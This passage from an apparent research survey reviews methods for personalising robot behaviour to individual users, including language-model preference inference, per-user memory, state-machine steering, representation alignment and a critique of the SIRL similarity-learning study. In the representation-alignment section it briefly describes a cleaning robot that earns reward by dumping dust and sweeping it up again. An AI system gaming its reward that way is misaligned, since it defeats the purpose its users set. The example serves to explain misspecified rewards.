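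If the robot's accuracy has averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 6 points, it asks a person questions when accuracy falls below 71%. It then proposes new rules and adopts them only if they do at least as well as the current ones on the situations it has met since the last change. When a person deliberately gave misleading answers, this check let through only two of 60 proposed changes. However, somebody has to tell the robot which of its earlier choices were right.

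### Working out what matters in a scene

When people give instructions, they often leave out preferences that seem obvious to them. Someone who asks a robot to throw away a can may not mention that it should stay away from electronics. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024) try to infer such preferences from demonstrations.

Suppose a user walks the robot straight over a shirt on the floor in one demonstration but around a drill in another. The instruction is the same both times and doesn't explain the detour. The method gives GPT-4 a description of both scenes and asks which hidden preferences could explain the difference and how likely each one is. It measures how uncertain the model is with the entropy

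H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

If GPT-4 gives "avoid electronics" a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. With five equally likely explanations, it is 1.61. The robot accepts the most likely explanation if the entropy is below a threshold of 1.0, and asks the user if it is above.

GPT-4 then uses the instruction and the preference to select the objects that matter. The program blanks out everything else in the camera image and trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations. The description therefore changes the policy's input. The laptop, for example, stays in the image because the user cares about electronics. On a real Spot robot, the policy avoided a laptop even though the training demonstrations had only shown a drill.

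In simulation, Peng and colleagues tested nine preferences with 20 demonstrations each. The method tended to do better than using the instruction alone, but the improvement was significant for only four. The researchers chose preferences that most people share, such as keeping away from a hot stove, so GPT-4 had a good chance of guessing them.

A separate study with 12 people aged 18 to 29 covered preferences that GPT-4 couldn't guess, such as a favourite food. Participants found that stating a preference in words took much less effort than editing a list of relevant features (p < 0.001). Policies based on their statements did better than policies based on the instruction alone in all three tasks.

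The entropy check can miss unusual users because it measures only whether GPT-4's guesses agree with each other. If nearly everyone who avoids a drill does so because it is sharp, the guesses could all give that reason, and the one user who is worried about damaging electronics would never be asked. Peng and colleagues note that internet text doesn't represent people's preferences globally, so confident guesses may be wrong more often for people who write little of that text.

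### Predicting from concepts such as fragility

*Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (Patel and Chernova, 2024) presents TAACo, a method that uses each user's own reasons to help describe their preferences. TAACo predicts whether a person wants the robot to do a household task now, do it later, remind them about it or leave it alone. The user states a preference for some tasks and can add a reason and a condition, such as "not when I'm asleep".

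The researchers interviewed five older adults, covering 74 to 85 tasks with each. One person would let the robot mix batter for a birthday cake because they trusted it to follow a recipe, but another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it themselves. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree on 40% of tasks by chance, a kappa of 0.23 means they agreed on about 54%.

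TAACo describes each task by how well its action, objects and location match concepts such as fragility or mundaneness. GPT-4 scores each match from 1 to 10. A porcelain jar might score 9 for fragility and a saucepan 2. A small network, trained only on the target user's feedback, then predicts what the person wants from these scores. If the user mentions a new concept when explaining a preference, TAACo adds it to its list of concepts. Training also encourages the network to give the most weight to the concepts the user named, so that it doesn't rely on coincidences in a small dataset.

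With 40 pieces of feedback, TAACo's predictions were 16% more accurate than GPT-4's and 54% more accurate than a system of explicit rules. Rules work poorly because people make so many exceptions that, by Patel and Chernova's calculation, users would need an average of 76.5 rules for every 100 situations. But 40 tasks is about half of what each person answered in the interview, and a network that learns from only one person is no use to a new user until they have given feedback.

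### Updating the description when preferences change

A written description can become out of date. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with PAHF, which keeps a separate memory for each user. Before acting, the robot searches this memory for relevant preferences. If the request is ambiguous and the search finds nothing, the robot asks the user. If it makes a mistake, the user corrects it, and a language model decides whether the correction contains anything worth storing.

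In the paper's example, the robot asks Kate which drink she prefers and stores "Coke". When it later brings her a Coke while she is sleepy, she explains that she prefers tea when she's tired, and the robot adds this condition. Her preference then changes to coffee. The robot brings tea without asking, because its memory contains a clear answer, and learns about the change only when she corrects it.

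Liang and colleagues prove that a robot needs both questions and corrections. Suppose it handles T requests, a share γ of them are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change K times. Before each ambiguous request, the robot asks k questions with m equally informative answers. The expected number of mistakes is then at most of the order of

K + γT / mᵏ.

With 1,000 requests, 200 of them ambiguous, five changes of preference and three yes/no questions per ambiguous request, this gives 5 + 200/8 = 30 mistakes. Guessing on the ambiguous requests and being wrong half the time would produce 100 mistakes on those requests alone. The robot has to ask 600 questions, although a real memory should reduce this number because one answer can settle many later requests. The proof also assumes that the robot fixes its memory after the first mistake that follows each change. If a user drinks the wrong tea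 for a month without complaining, the robot would make many more mistakes.

The researchers tested PAHF on simulated object-handling and online shopping tasks. The robot or shopping agent started with no information about a user, learned their preferences, and then had to adapt when those preferences changed. PAHF learned faster and made fewer mistakes than versions with no memory or with only one kind of feedback. Starting with an empty memory is a fair way to test how PAHF handles a new user, but it doesn't use anything learned from earlier users. Like CLIPR and TAACo, PAHF relies on a language model's general knowledge, whereas other methods learn from training users.

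### Wrong and incomplete descriptions

The main advantage of text is that the user can check it. If CLIPR wrongly writes that C wants the mug held high, C can see the mistake and correct the rule. Nobody can check the 512 numbers that make up a VPL code in Nam and colleagues' experiments this way. Nam and colleagues suggest letting people edit or remove parts of the summaries of their preferences. A readable summary can also expose private information, so they recommend removing sensitive details before training. TAACo can store its data locally because it never needs data from other people.

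Checking a description works only if people can recognise their own preferences in it. Many of Basu and colleagues' students misjudged their own driving style, and few of Ingraham and colleagues' exoskeleton users could have named the torque they preferred, such as 14 newton-metres. For preferences like these, a slider or a comparison between two motions is likely to work better than a conversation. Words are more useful for choices between objects, places and people's roles, which may be why most of the tests above involve drinks, snacks and chores.

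### From a correct description to the right behaviour

A robot can fail to follow a user's preference even when it has an accurate description of it. In *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They compared their method, ReStruct, with π0.5, a large model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. They trained both on the same demonstrations and, for π0.5, added the preference to the instruction. The table covers the first preference tested in each task.

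| Task | π0.5, task completed | π0.5, completed as asked | ReStruct, task completed | ReStruct, completed as asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes (simulated) | 85.9% | 37.5% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Inserting a peg (simulated) | 75.0% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Sequential pushing (simulated) | 31.2% | 26.6% | 53.1% | 50.0% |
| Sorting cans (real robot) | 78.1% | 43.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Passing a teapot (real robot) | 81.2% | 18.8% | 100% | 100% |
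| Placing cones (real robot) | 43.8% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |

With the teapot, π0.5 usually completed the task, but in about three-quarters of its successes it didn't follow the preference. A researcher who measured only task success would have missed this.

ReStruct starts from a policy with two parts. A state machine lists the phases of the task, such as reaching and grasping, and what the robot must observe to move from one to the next. A neural network, the controller, produces the movements. To follow a new preference, ReStruct changes the state machine and leaves the controller frozen:

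1. A model that processes images and text turns the preference into a logical formula about the order of events. If the existing phases are too coarse, it splits them, for example dividing "pick" into "pick red cube" and "pick blue cube".
2. Standard software converts the formula into a second state machine, which accepts only sequences that satisfy it.
3. ReStruct combines the two machines, so that only sequences allowed by both remain.
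4. It replays stored demonstrations through the combined machine and discards those that break the preference. The actions from the rest become suggestions, which the controller chooses between and adjusts.

For "pick the red cube first", the paper gives the formula

◇(pick red ∧ ○◇ pick blue),

where ◇ means "eventually" and ○ means "at the next step". It requires the robot to pick the red cube at some point and the blue one later. Read literally, it also allows blue, red, blue. This is harmless if the robot picks each cube only once, but a small error in a formula could matter in other tasks. Pan and colleagues list the reliance on generated formulas as a limitation and suggest refining them over several rounds.

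The replay step is needed because a logical plan can be physically impossible. For example, a robot that has learned to drop a can into a bin might grip it from above. If a user wants the can on a shelf and the robot uses the same grip, the gripper won't fit into the shelf. When Pan and colleagues removed the replay step, the share of cube-stacking attempts completed as asked fell from 98.4% to 14.1%.

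Across all the preferences tested, ReStruct completed the task as asked in 70.9% of simulated attempts and 92.5% of attempts on the real robot. The researchers wrote the preferences themselves, so these figures don't reflect the difficulty of finding out what a new user wants. ReStruct is also limited to behaviour that appears in the demonstrations, or new combinations of it. It could serve C if some demonstrations kept the mug low and the state machine could tell low paths from high ones. If every demonstration carried the mug at shoulder height, the robot would have no low movement to choose, even though C's sentence was clear.

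## What representation alignment is and why it might help

New weights can't serve a user who cares about a missing feature, such as how level the mug stays. Another approach is to improve the features first, by training the encoder to describe trajectories in the terms people use. The degree to which the encoder succeeds is its representation alignment. (The term has a second meaning in machine learning, described in *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026), where a network's internal features are matched to those of another pretrained network rather than to people.)

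### The person's features and the robot's

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, give a formal definition. A person and a robot observe the same trajectory τ through different senses. The person reduces it to a few features φ_H(τ) and judges it by those, while the robot's encoder produces its own features φ_R(τ). The alignment between them is

ψ = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(τ) − φ_H(τ)‖² − λ × (number of robot features).

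The sum covers all possible trajectories, and F is a matrix that approximates each of the person's features as a weighted sum of the robot's. The first term is the error left by the best such matrix. The second term penalises extra features, because they could lead the robot to rely on coincidences in its data, and λ sets the size of this penalty.

Weighted sums are useful here because they keep the reward simple. If Fᵀφ_R equals φ_H exactly, then

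w · φ_H = (Fw) · φ_R,

so any reward that is linear in the person's features is also linear in the robot's. The robot doesn't need a feature that means "height". If one of its features is height plus laptop distance and another is height minus laptop distance, half their sum gives the height.

A robot could also use its raw sensor readings as features. These may contain everything the person notices, but there are many of them, and a weighted sum of joint positions can't give the distance to a laptop.

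When the two sets of features differ, the robot can learn the wrong reward. The person answers using φ_H, but the robot fits the answers as if they came from φ_R. Bobu and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose reward depends only on how much dust it collects. It can get more reward by dumping the dust and sweeping it up again, because no feature records that it made the floor dirty. Irrelevant features can also cause this error, as the signed spoon distance did in Tien and colleagues' feeding task.

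Nobody can observe φ_H directly, and Bobu and colleagues don't offer a practical way to maximise ψ. In simulations, researchers choose φ_H themselves.

### Comparing distances instead of features

A second definition requires only similarity judgements, which people can give. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, use questions of the form "is x closer to y than to z?" Each question is a triplet, and n objects give n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 triplets. Alignment is the share of triplets for which two representations give the same answer.

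The high path (0.9, 0.2), the wide path (0.2, 0.9) and the low path (0, 0.8) give three triplets. For a person who uses height and laptop distance equally, the wide and low paths are 0.22 apart, the high and wide paths 0.99, and the high and low paths 1.08. The table compares this person with four possible robots.

| Robot's features | Triplets that agree | Can weighted sums recover both of the person's features? |
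|---|---|---|
| Height, laptop distance | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Height, 3 × laptop distance | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Height only | 3 of 3 | No |
| Laptop distance only | 2 of 3 | No |

The two definitions can give different results. Multiplying one feature by three changes which paths look similar but loses no information. A robot that ignores the laptop, however, can still get every triplet right. A high triplet score on a few examples therefore doesn't guarantee that the robot has the features a new user needs, though a larger and more varied set of paths would probably reveal the missing feature.

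### The argument for transfer

The case for aligning the robot's representation before it meets a new user has four steps:

1. People judge a task by the same features and differ mainly in how they weight them.
2. An aligned representation contains those features.
3. The robot can therefore keep its encoder and learn only the new user's weights.
4. There are few weights, so a few answers are enough.

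*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which trains an encoder on people's similarity judgements, illustrates the first step with one person on different days. On one day the person wants a favourite mug carried close to the table in case it falls, and on another they want a steaming meal held well above the table. Both preferences use the same features with different weights.

Their simulated robot arm shows how much representation alignment might reduce what a robot has to learn. Each trajectory has 21 states, each described by 97 numbers, for a total of 2,037 raw inputs. The simulated users care about only four features: height above the table, whether the gripper is upright, distance from a laptop and distance from a person. A linear reward needs 4 weights on these features and 2,037 on the raw inputs, about 500 times as many.

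If estimating each weight took ten answers, at three to five seconds each, the four features would take two to three minutes and the raw inputs 17 to 28 hours. The true ratio between these times could be quite different. Many raw inputs are redundant (a rotation matrix uses nine numbers to describe three angles), so a model that penalises large weights would need far fewer answers. But a linear reward on raw inputs can't represent distances, and a neural network that can represent them would have even more parameters.

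### How many answers a new user needs

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove a bound for this kind of transfer. Suppose N training users answer n queries each, and a model learns k shared features from them. It then freezes the features and fits k weights to n answers from a new user. Leaving out constants and a regularisation term, the resulting policy's expected reward falls short of the best policy's by at most

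coverage × √[ k × complexity / (N × n) + k / n ].

"Complexity" measures how flexible the encoder is. "Coverage" grows when the recorded trajectories don't include the behaviour the new user wants. The first term comes from errors in the shared features and shrinks as more people contribute. The second comes from errors in the new user's weights, and only their answers reduce it. Park and colleagues prove that no method can avoid an error of the order of √(k/n) in the worst case, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers.

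Sharing features also reduces the number of parameters to learn. With 30 users and 2,037 raw inputs, a separate linear reward for each user would need 61,110 weights in total. A shared linear encoder that produces four features needs 8,148 weights, plus four for each user, which makes 8,268.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Every user's reward is a weighted sum of the same k features.
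- The training users' weights vary in all k directions.
- Only one set of features fits the data, apart from rotations of it.
- There are enough trajectories to estimate how the features vary together.

Users A and B, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), satisfy the second assumption for height and laptop distance. If everyone in training were like A, their answers would contain no information about the laptop. The theorem can apply to user C because C's weights (−1, 1) use the same two directions. But if no recorded trajectory carries the mug low, the coverage factor is large and the bound for C is very weak.

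Chen and colleagues prove a related result for PAL, in which each user is a mixture of K prototypes. If D numbers describe each item, the extra prediction error for new users is at most of the order of

√[ (D² + DK²) / N ] + √(K / n).

The number of answers a new user must give therefore grows with the number of prototypes, not with the size of the item's description. In the researchers' simulations, 40 answers were enough to make accuracy for unseen users comparable to accuracy for training users.

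This proof assumes that the learned map is linear, that new users come from the same population as the training users, and that the compared items are spread uniformly over a sphere, which robot trajectories are not. The result also measures error relative to the best model of PAL's form, so it leaves out any error due to a missing prototype or feature, such as the error for user C when the only prototypes are A and B.

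Neither theorem gives a usable number of questions. One constant in Park and colleagues' bound multiplies the k/n term by about 70 when rewards range from −1 to 1. With D = 10 and K = 4, the first term in PAL's bound falls to 0.1 only with 26,000 training users, even if we ignore the constants. These are worst-case bounds, so a robot may do well with far fewer people, but we can't use them to determine whether 30 are enough.

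### A user who cares about speed

The first step of the argument fails for user D, who cares only about speed. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, describe a similar person, who wants coffee as quickly as possible and doesn't mind a mess. Suppose D compares two trips along the high path, one taking two seconds and the other six. Both have features (0.9, 0.2), so any weights on height and laptop distance give a probability of 0.50 that D picks the faster trip, although D always picks it.

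The error can be hard to notice. If the high path in the robot's questions always takes two seconds and the wide path four, D always chooses the high path. The robot infers that D is like user A and predicts every answer correctly, but it then carries D's mug high, possibly very slowly. Bobu and Peng call this feature confusion, where the representation lacks what the person cares about but can still explain their answers. Questions that vary speed separately from the path would reveal the problem, although after only a few, the robot might mistake D's unexpected answers for carelessness.

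One fix is to include more features, and for a robot with several users, Bobu and colleagues suggest combining everyone's. This helps D only if someone who cares about speed took part when the robot learned its features. Adding features also makes learning slower for everyone, because by the √(k/n) rule, a robot with 16 features needs about four times as many answers from each new user as a robot with four.

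The second step can fail even when the robot has a feature for everything people care about, because it may have learned those features badly. Bobu and colleagues review an experiment in which people taught a robot one feature at a time. Rewards built on well-taught features had about a third of the error of rewards learned from raw inputs, but with noisy features the errors were comparable. Some of the noisy features came from novices, who are the people most likely to teach a household robot.

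The third step concerns only the reward. The robot still needs a policy that can act on the new weights, and Kalra and colleagues' kitchen results show that the policy can perform badly even when the reward model predicts most answers correctly.

### Alignment and learning from few examples

The survey *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) treats it as an open question whether similar representations lead to similar behaviour. Most of the direct evidence on learning from few examples comes from image recognition, where the task is to learn a new category rather than a new person's preferences.

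Sucholutsky and Griffiths' theory predicts that more alignment isn't always better. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering triplet questions, and the student interprets each answer in its own representation. If the two disagree on a share ε of triplets, the minimum number of questions is proportional to

1 / [1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)].

With 10% disagreement, the student needs 1.9 times as many questions as with none. With 30% it needs 8.4 times as many, and at 50% the answers carry no information. With 90% it again needs only 1.9 times as many, because a student who knows that most answers are backwards can reverse them. Few-shot performance should therefore be U-shaped when plotted against alignment.

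Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image-recognition models, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier on 1 to 80 examples of each new category. The most aligned models learned best, and the least aligned ones did better than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared when the models had to recognise familiar objects in unfamiliar styles. Each cell in the table is the average accuracy of five models.

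| Test images | Highest alignment | Closest to average | Lowest alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Alignment predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from one example per category. The researchers controlled for accuracy on the original training task, but not for every difference between models. For example, the BEiT models all had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so the left side of the U may partly reflect their other strengths. The researchers also centred the U on the average model, although in theory its lowest point is at 50% agreement.

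The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used to measure alignment. An encoder that matches people's judgements about how a robot should carry mugs may therefore be no more useful than any other when the robot has to scratch an itch.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) later changed the alignment of existing models, which gives stronger evidence than comparing models that differ in many ways. They first adjusted a large vision model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three images. They then used this model to label many more triplets and trained other vision models on the labels. Accuracy with one example per category improved in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten image datasets. This supports the right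 side of the U but provides little evidence about the left.

The aligned models matched the majority choice on broad categories 66% to 69% of the time, above the 62% agreement between people. Alignment had made them more similar to the average person than people are to one another. This could be a drawback for a robot's new user, because the average can hide how an individual sees the task. Sucholutsky and Griffiths make the same point about their own data, which pool many people's judgements.

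Newer work confirms that this training changes representations, but its practical benefits are less consistent. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine of the aligned models with their originals and found that alignment raised accuracy at predicting people's triplet choices from 48.0% to 57.9%. The paper didn't test learning from few examples. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) applied a different alignment method to models that process images and text. Their scores improved on one general benchmark and fell slightly on another.

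### What a fair test needs

Testing the transfer argument on robots requires test users who contributed to neither the encoder nor the reward model. If the people who taught the features also serve as the "new" users, the features may suit their habits, and the test will include a user like D only if one of those people was like D.

For a fair comparison, rival methods should also get the same amount of human data. Otherwise, the aligned method might perform better simply because people spent more time teaching it. Suppose an aligned encoder learns from 100 similarity questions, each showing three trajectories. A rival that learns from preference queries, which show two trajectories each, should get 150 extra queries so that people watch 300 trajectories in both cases.

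The third control is an unaligned encoder of the same size. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that larger language models, and those with more numbers in their internal representations, tend to be more aligned with people. Comparing a large aligned encoder with a small unaligned one would therefore mix the effects of size and alignment. Comparing four learned features with 2,037 raw inputs has a similar problem, because any four-feature encoder, aligned or not, leaves fewer weights to fit. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, random directions gave most of the improvement that PCA directions did. A good control would be the same network, trained for just as long on the same similarity questions with the answers shuffled.

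## Learning shared features from similarity judgements

An aligned encoder should help people who had no part in training it. *SIRL*, by Bobu and colleagues, is one of the few robot methods tested for this with real people. The robot shows a person three trajectories, and the person picks the two most alike.

People with opposite preferences can give the same answer, because they judge which trajectories are similar, not which is best. Someone who wants the mug high and someone who wants it low would probably both pair the wide path with the low path, because both notice height. Answers from many people can therefore train one encoder without cancelling out, unlike pooled preferences.

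Bobu and colleagues ask for the most similar pair because people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones. If the robot asked "are these two similar?", each person would have to choose their own threshold for "similar".

### From answers to features

SIRL's encoder φ turns each trajectory into a short vector, and d(τ₁, τ₂) is the squared distance between two of these vectors. Suppose a person pairs τ₁ with τ₂ and leaves out τ₃. The loss for that answer is

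max(0, d(τ₁, τ₂) − d(τ₁, τ₃) + α) + max(0, d(τ₂, τ₁) − d(τ₂, τ₃) + α),

where α is a margin. Each term has the same form as the loss in P3L. SIRL needs two of them because the person hasn't named either member of the pair as the reference, so each takes a turn.

For example, suppose the encoder outputs a single number, the margin is 0.5, and a person pairs the wide path with the low one.

| | Low path | Wide path | High path | First term | Second term | Loss |
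|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.14 | 1.34 | 2.48 |
| After training | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before training, the encoder puts the high path between the other two. Training moves the wide path towards the low one and the high path away from both, until the margin is satisfied. The loss does not depend on whether being high is good or bad.

With enough similarity judgements, the encoder should place trajectories close together when they share the features people notice, even if the motions differ. In a small grid world, the trained encoder grouped routes that kept the cup on its side and stayed far from a laptop, although they passed through different squares. P3L's encoder is trained without labels, so it may group motions by details that nobody cares about.

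In the second stage, SIRL freezes the encoder and trains a separate reward network on one person's preference queries, using the Bradley-Terry model. Unlike a weighted sum of heights, this network can represent an ideal height of 0.5. It also has far more parameters than the handful of weights in w · φ(τ). In the robot-arm task, its two hidden layers of 1,024 units give it about a million. SIRL's results therefore don't directly test the argument that a new user needs to answer few queries because there are few weights to fit, although the network's input is a short vector instead of 2,037 raw values.

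### The simulated tests

Bobu and colleagues used two simulated environments. In the grid world, a robot crosses a 5 × 5 grid between opposite corners, and the simulated people care about its distance from a laptop and two obstacles, and about the angle at which it holds its cup at the end. The other is the robot arm described earlier, with its four features.

The simulated people answer similarity questions by pairing the two trajectories that are closest in the four true features. The test users' rewards are weighted sums of the same features. The simulations therefore assume that everyone judges by the same features, and test whether similarity questions are a good way to find them.

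The researchers compared SIRL with several encoders of the same size:

| Encoder | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| SIRL | Similarity questions |
| Autoencoder | Trajectories alone, by compressing and reconstructing them |
| Preference encoder, 10 or 50 users | Preference queries, divided equally between the users |
| Preference encoder, one user | Preference queries answered by an ideal user who weights all four features equally |
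| Random encoder | Nothing, since its initial weights are random |

SIRL and the preference encoders received the same number of questions, between 100 and 1,000. But 1,000 questions included 3,000 trajectories for SIRL and 2,000 for the preference encoders. If a fair test requires equal numbers of trajectories to be viewed, SIRL had an advantage because it received 50% more.

The first measure of success was how well a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs could predict the true features of new trajectories, which is close to the formal definition of alignment. The second was preference accuracy for 20 test users with randomly chosen rewards. Each test user gave between 10 and 190 answers. At five seconds per answer, 190 answers would take a person about 16 minutes.

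SIRL predicted the true features better than every other encoder in both environments, given enough questions. With 1,000 questions, it also had the highest preference accuracy in both. Training it first as an autoencoder helped in the grid world but hurt in the robot-arm task, where the autoencoder alone did very badly. An autoencoder has to reproduce every joint position and rotation. Most of those 2,037 numbers matter little to the user, so the autoencoder's short vector may have had little room for the features that matter.

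### Why a random encoder often won

The random encoder often did better than the encoders trained on preferences, even though it had learned from no answers and they had learned from up to 1,000.

The mug example shows how preference training can hurt. Suppose every training user gives height and laptop distance a weight of 0.5 each. The high path and the wide path then both have a reward of 0.55, so an encoder can predict these users' answers perfectly while giving the two paths the same vector. User A, who cares only about height, prefers the high path, but this encoder has discarded the difference between the two paths. A random encoder mixes its inputs arbitrarily, so it is unlikely to give two such different paths the same vector.

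Preference encoders can also learn features that match users' preferences only by coincidence. If the trajectories that training users like happen to keep the robot's elbow bent, the encoder may represent the elbow's position instead of what the users care about. Bobu and colleagues conclude that starting from the wrong features can be worse than learning from scratch.

Training on more users can reveal more features, but with a fixed budget it leaves fewer answers from each user. In the grid world, ten users worked better than either one or 50, and the encoder trained on 50 users predicted the true features worse than the random encoder did. With a budget of 100 to 1,000 answers, 50 users supply only two to 20 each, which is very little for fitting a separate reward to each of them. Barreto and colleagues' bound favours spreading answers over as many people as possible, but it doesn't guarantee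 that the model can learn anything useful from two answers per person. SIRL avoids this trade-off because its questions don't depend on each person's reward.

Bobu and colleagues found that SIRL worked best with its encoder frozen, while every other method worked best when the new user's answers could also change the encoder. They compared each method in its best setting. The "random encoder" in these results therefore learns a reward from scratch for each user. One practical advantage is that it has no earlier training to undo.

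### How many similarity questions are enough

In the grid world, 100 questions worked about as well as 1,000. If the robot moves one square at a time, there are only 70 shortest routes between two opposite corners. With seven possible cup angles for each route, that makes 490 trajectories, and 100 questions can cover up to 300 of them.

For the robot arm, which has a continuous range of motions, 100 questions were too few. SIRL's predictions were random unless the encoder was first trained as an autoencoder, and then SIRL did about as well as the autoencoder alone. The arm's encoder has roughly three million parameters, while 100 choices among three pairs carry at most 158 bits of information. Freezing the encoder made the problem worse because the new user's answers couldn't correct a bad one. With 500 or 1,000 questions, SIRL began to do better than the other methods.

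If each similarity question took ten seconds, one person would need nearly three hours to answer 1,000, but ten people could split them and spend about 17 minutes each. A developer could also check whether there are enough answers while collecting them. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) uses similarity judgements to search for varied solutions to a problem, and found that its results improved as the model got better at predicting judgements held back from training. For SIRL, random guessing would pick the right pair a third of the time. An encoder that does little better than chance on held-back answers is probably not ready to freeze.

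Choosing the questions carefully should also reduce the number needed. SIRL picks its trajectories at random. For swarms of simple robots, *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) first trains a network on triplets that need no human labels, then actively selects the similarity questions that people answer. Bobu and colleagues suggest a similar step for SIRL, basing each round of questions on the robot's current estimate of the important features.

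### Ten people, leaving one out at a time

Bobu and colleagues then tested SIRL with ten people aged 20 to 28 from a university campus, most of whom had a technical background. They simplified the simulated arm task to two features, height above the table and distance from a laptop, and explained both to every participant. Each person practised and then answered 100 similarity questions, and could replay the trajectories and rotate the view.

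The researchers then gave each person a scenario that implied a preference. In one, there was smoke in the kitchen, so the robot should stay high above the table. In another, the mug was also empty, so it should stay close to the laptop. In the earlier mug example, this second scenario would give weights of (1, −1), the opposite of user C's. Each participant answered 100 preference queries for their scenario. The researchers trained the reward network on 70 of these answers, tested its predictions on the other 30, and averaged the accuracy over 50 such splits.

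To imitate a new user, they trained the encoder on nine people's similarity answers, fitted a reward to the tenth person's preferences, and repeated this for each participant. They also tested the full ten-person encoder on its own contributors, and on simulated users whose answers had no noise. In each case they compared SIRL's preference accuracy with the random encoder's:

| Encoder trained on | Preferences tested | F(1, 18) | p |
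|---|---|---|---|
| All ten people | The same ten people's | 6.02 | 0.025 |
| Nine people | The tenth person's | 4.75 | 0.043 |
| All ten people | Ten simulated users' | 16.11 | < 0.001 |

SIRL's accuracy was higher in all three comparisons. F is the variation between the two methods divided by the variation within them, so a larger value is stronger evidence of a difference. Accuracy was almost the same for the held-out person as for contributors. SIRL's encoder also predicted the two true features about twice as well as the random encoder did (p < 0.0001).

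The held-out result is encouraging but fragile. The reported p-value matches the F statistic. A 95% confidence interval based on that test would run from almost zero to about twice the observed difference, so the real benefit could be tiny. After correcting for the three comparisons, only the result for simulated users would remain significant at the 5% level.

The calculation also treats the scores as 20 independent measurements, but the same ten people supplied the scores for both encoders. A paired test would have suited this design better and might have given a stronger result. However, the ten held-out tests aren't independent either, because any two of the nine-person encoders share 800 of their 900 answers.

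The similarity between contributors and held-out people is weaker evidence than it seems. Each contributor supplied only a tenth of the encoder's training data. Leaving one out still leaves 900 answers about the same two features, so the encoder would probably change little. Comparing it with an encoder trained only on the person's own answers would show more clearly how much is lost by relying on other people's answers.

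SIRL did slightly better for the six people whose scenarios involved both features than for the group as a whole. Bobu and colleagues suspect the encoder had partly merged height and laptop distance. Such an encoder would work worst for someone like user A or B, who cares about only one of the two.

### New weights, but no new features

The held-out person in this study was new to the encoder, but their preference was a new combination of features that all the participants had just heard described. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they almost "engineered" the participants' representations. The study therefore tests whether an encoder can serve a user like C, but not whether it can serve user D, who cares about speed.

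Similarity training could even make things worse for D. Suppose the robot shows a fast trip and a slow trip along the high path, plus a fast trip along the wide path. Nine people pair the two high trips, and D pairs the two fast ones. The encoder will mostly fit the nine people's answers and place the high trips close together. If it gives them identical features, no reward built on those frozen features can favour the faster of the two, however many preference queries D answers. SIRL's encoder also takes trajectories with a fixed number of states, so it might not capture a trip's duration at all. SIRL suggests a recurrent network for trajectories of different lengths.

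Users with the same features can also disagree about similarity. Some participants found it hard to choose when one pair matched in height and another matched in distance from the laptop. Their choice may depend on which feature they care about more, so similarity answers may reflect some of the preferences they are meant to exclude. Others judged the same trajectories differently depending on the camera angle. Since people took longer over some questions than others, Bobu and colleagues propose using response time to decide how much to trust each answer.

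In *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024) use a measure of similarity that depends on the person's intent. When their simulated arm can't safely pick up the object a person asked for, it offers the most similar object that it can pick up. One of their scenes has a red bowl, a brown bowl and a red mug. If the robot can't lift the red bowl, someone who wants soup needs the brown bowl, but someone setting a red table might prefer the mug. An encoder trained on everybody's pooled answers has to place either the brown bowl or the mug closer to the red bowl, so it will make the wrong offer to some people.

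Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL only with the random encoder in the human study because it had been the best realistic alternative in simulation. But SIRL was trained on 900 answers from other people, and the random encoder was trained on none. The result suggests that those answers are useful, but it doesn't show that similarity questions are the best use of people's time. The researchers could have tested this with a much tougher comparison, an encoder trained on the 900 preference queries that the same nine contributors had already answered between them.

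The study also did not run a policy. Participants judged trajectories that the researchers had generated in advance by bending the shortest paths between random start and end points. A policy that maximises the learned reward could produce bad motions unlike any of these, as Tien and colleagues' feeding robot did.

### Later tests and alternatives

No one seems to have published a replication of the ten-person test with a larger group, or with people who bring their own preferences. The closest successor, from 2025, replaced similarity questions with the choices people already make when they customise a robot. People explore the behaviours that interest them and ignore the rest, and an encoder can learn from that difference. Twenty-five people designed signals for a small social robot called Kuri, and a different group of 42 tested the resulting features. When used to elicit the second group's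 preferences, these features did better than self-supervised ones on completeness, simplicity, minimality and explainability.

The study's test group was larger than SIRL's and included none of the people who supplied the training data, so it is better evidence that learned features can work for new users. The study also compared the learned features with a trained alternative instead of a random encoder. But designing signals involves different features from carrying a mug past a laptop, and the result doesn't establish that similarity questions would work equally well.

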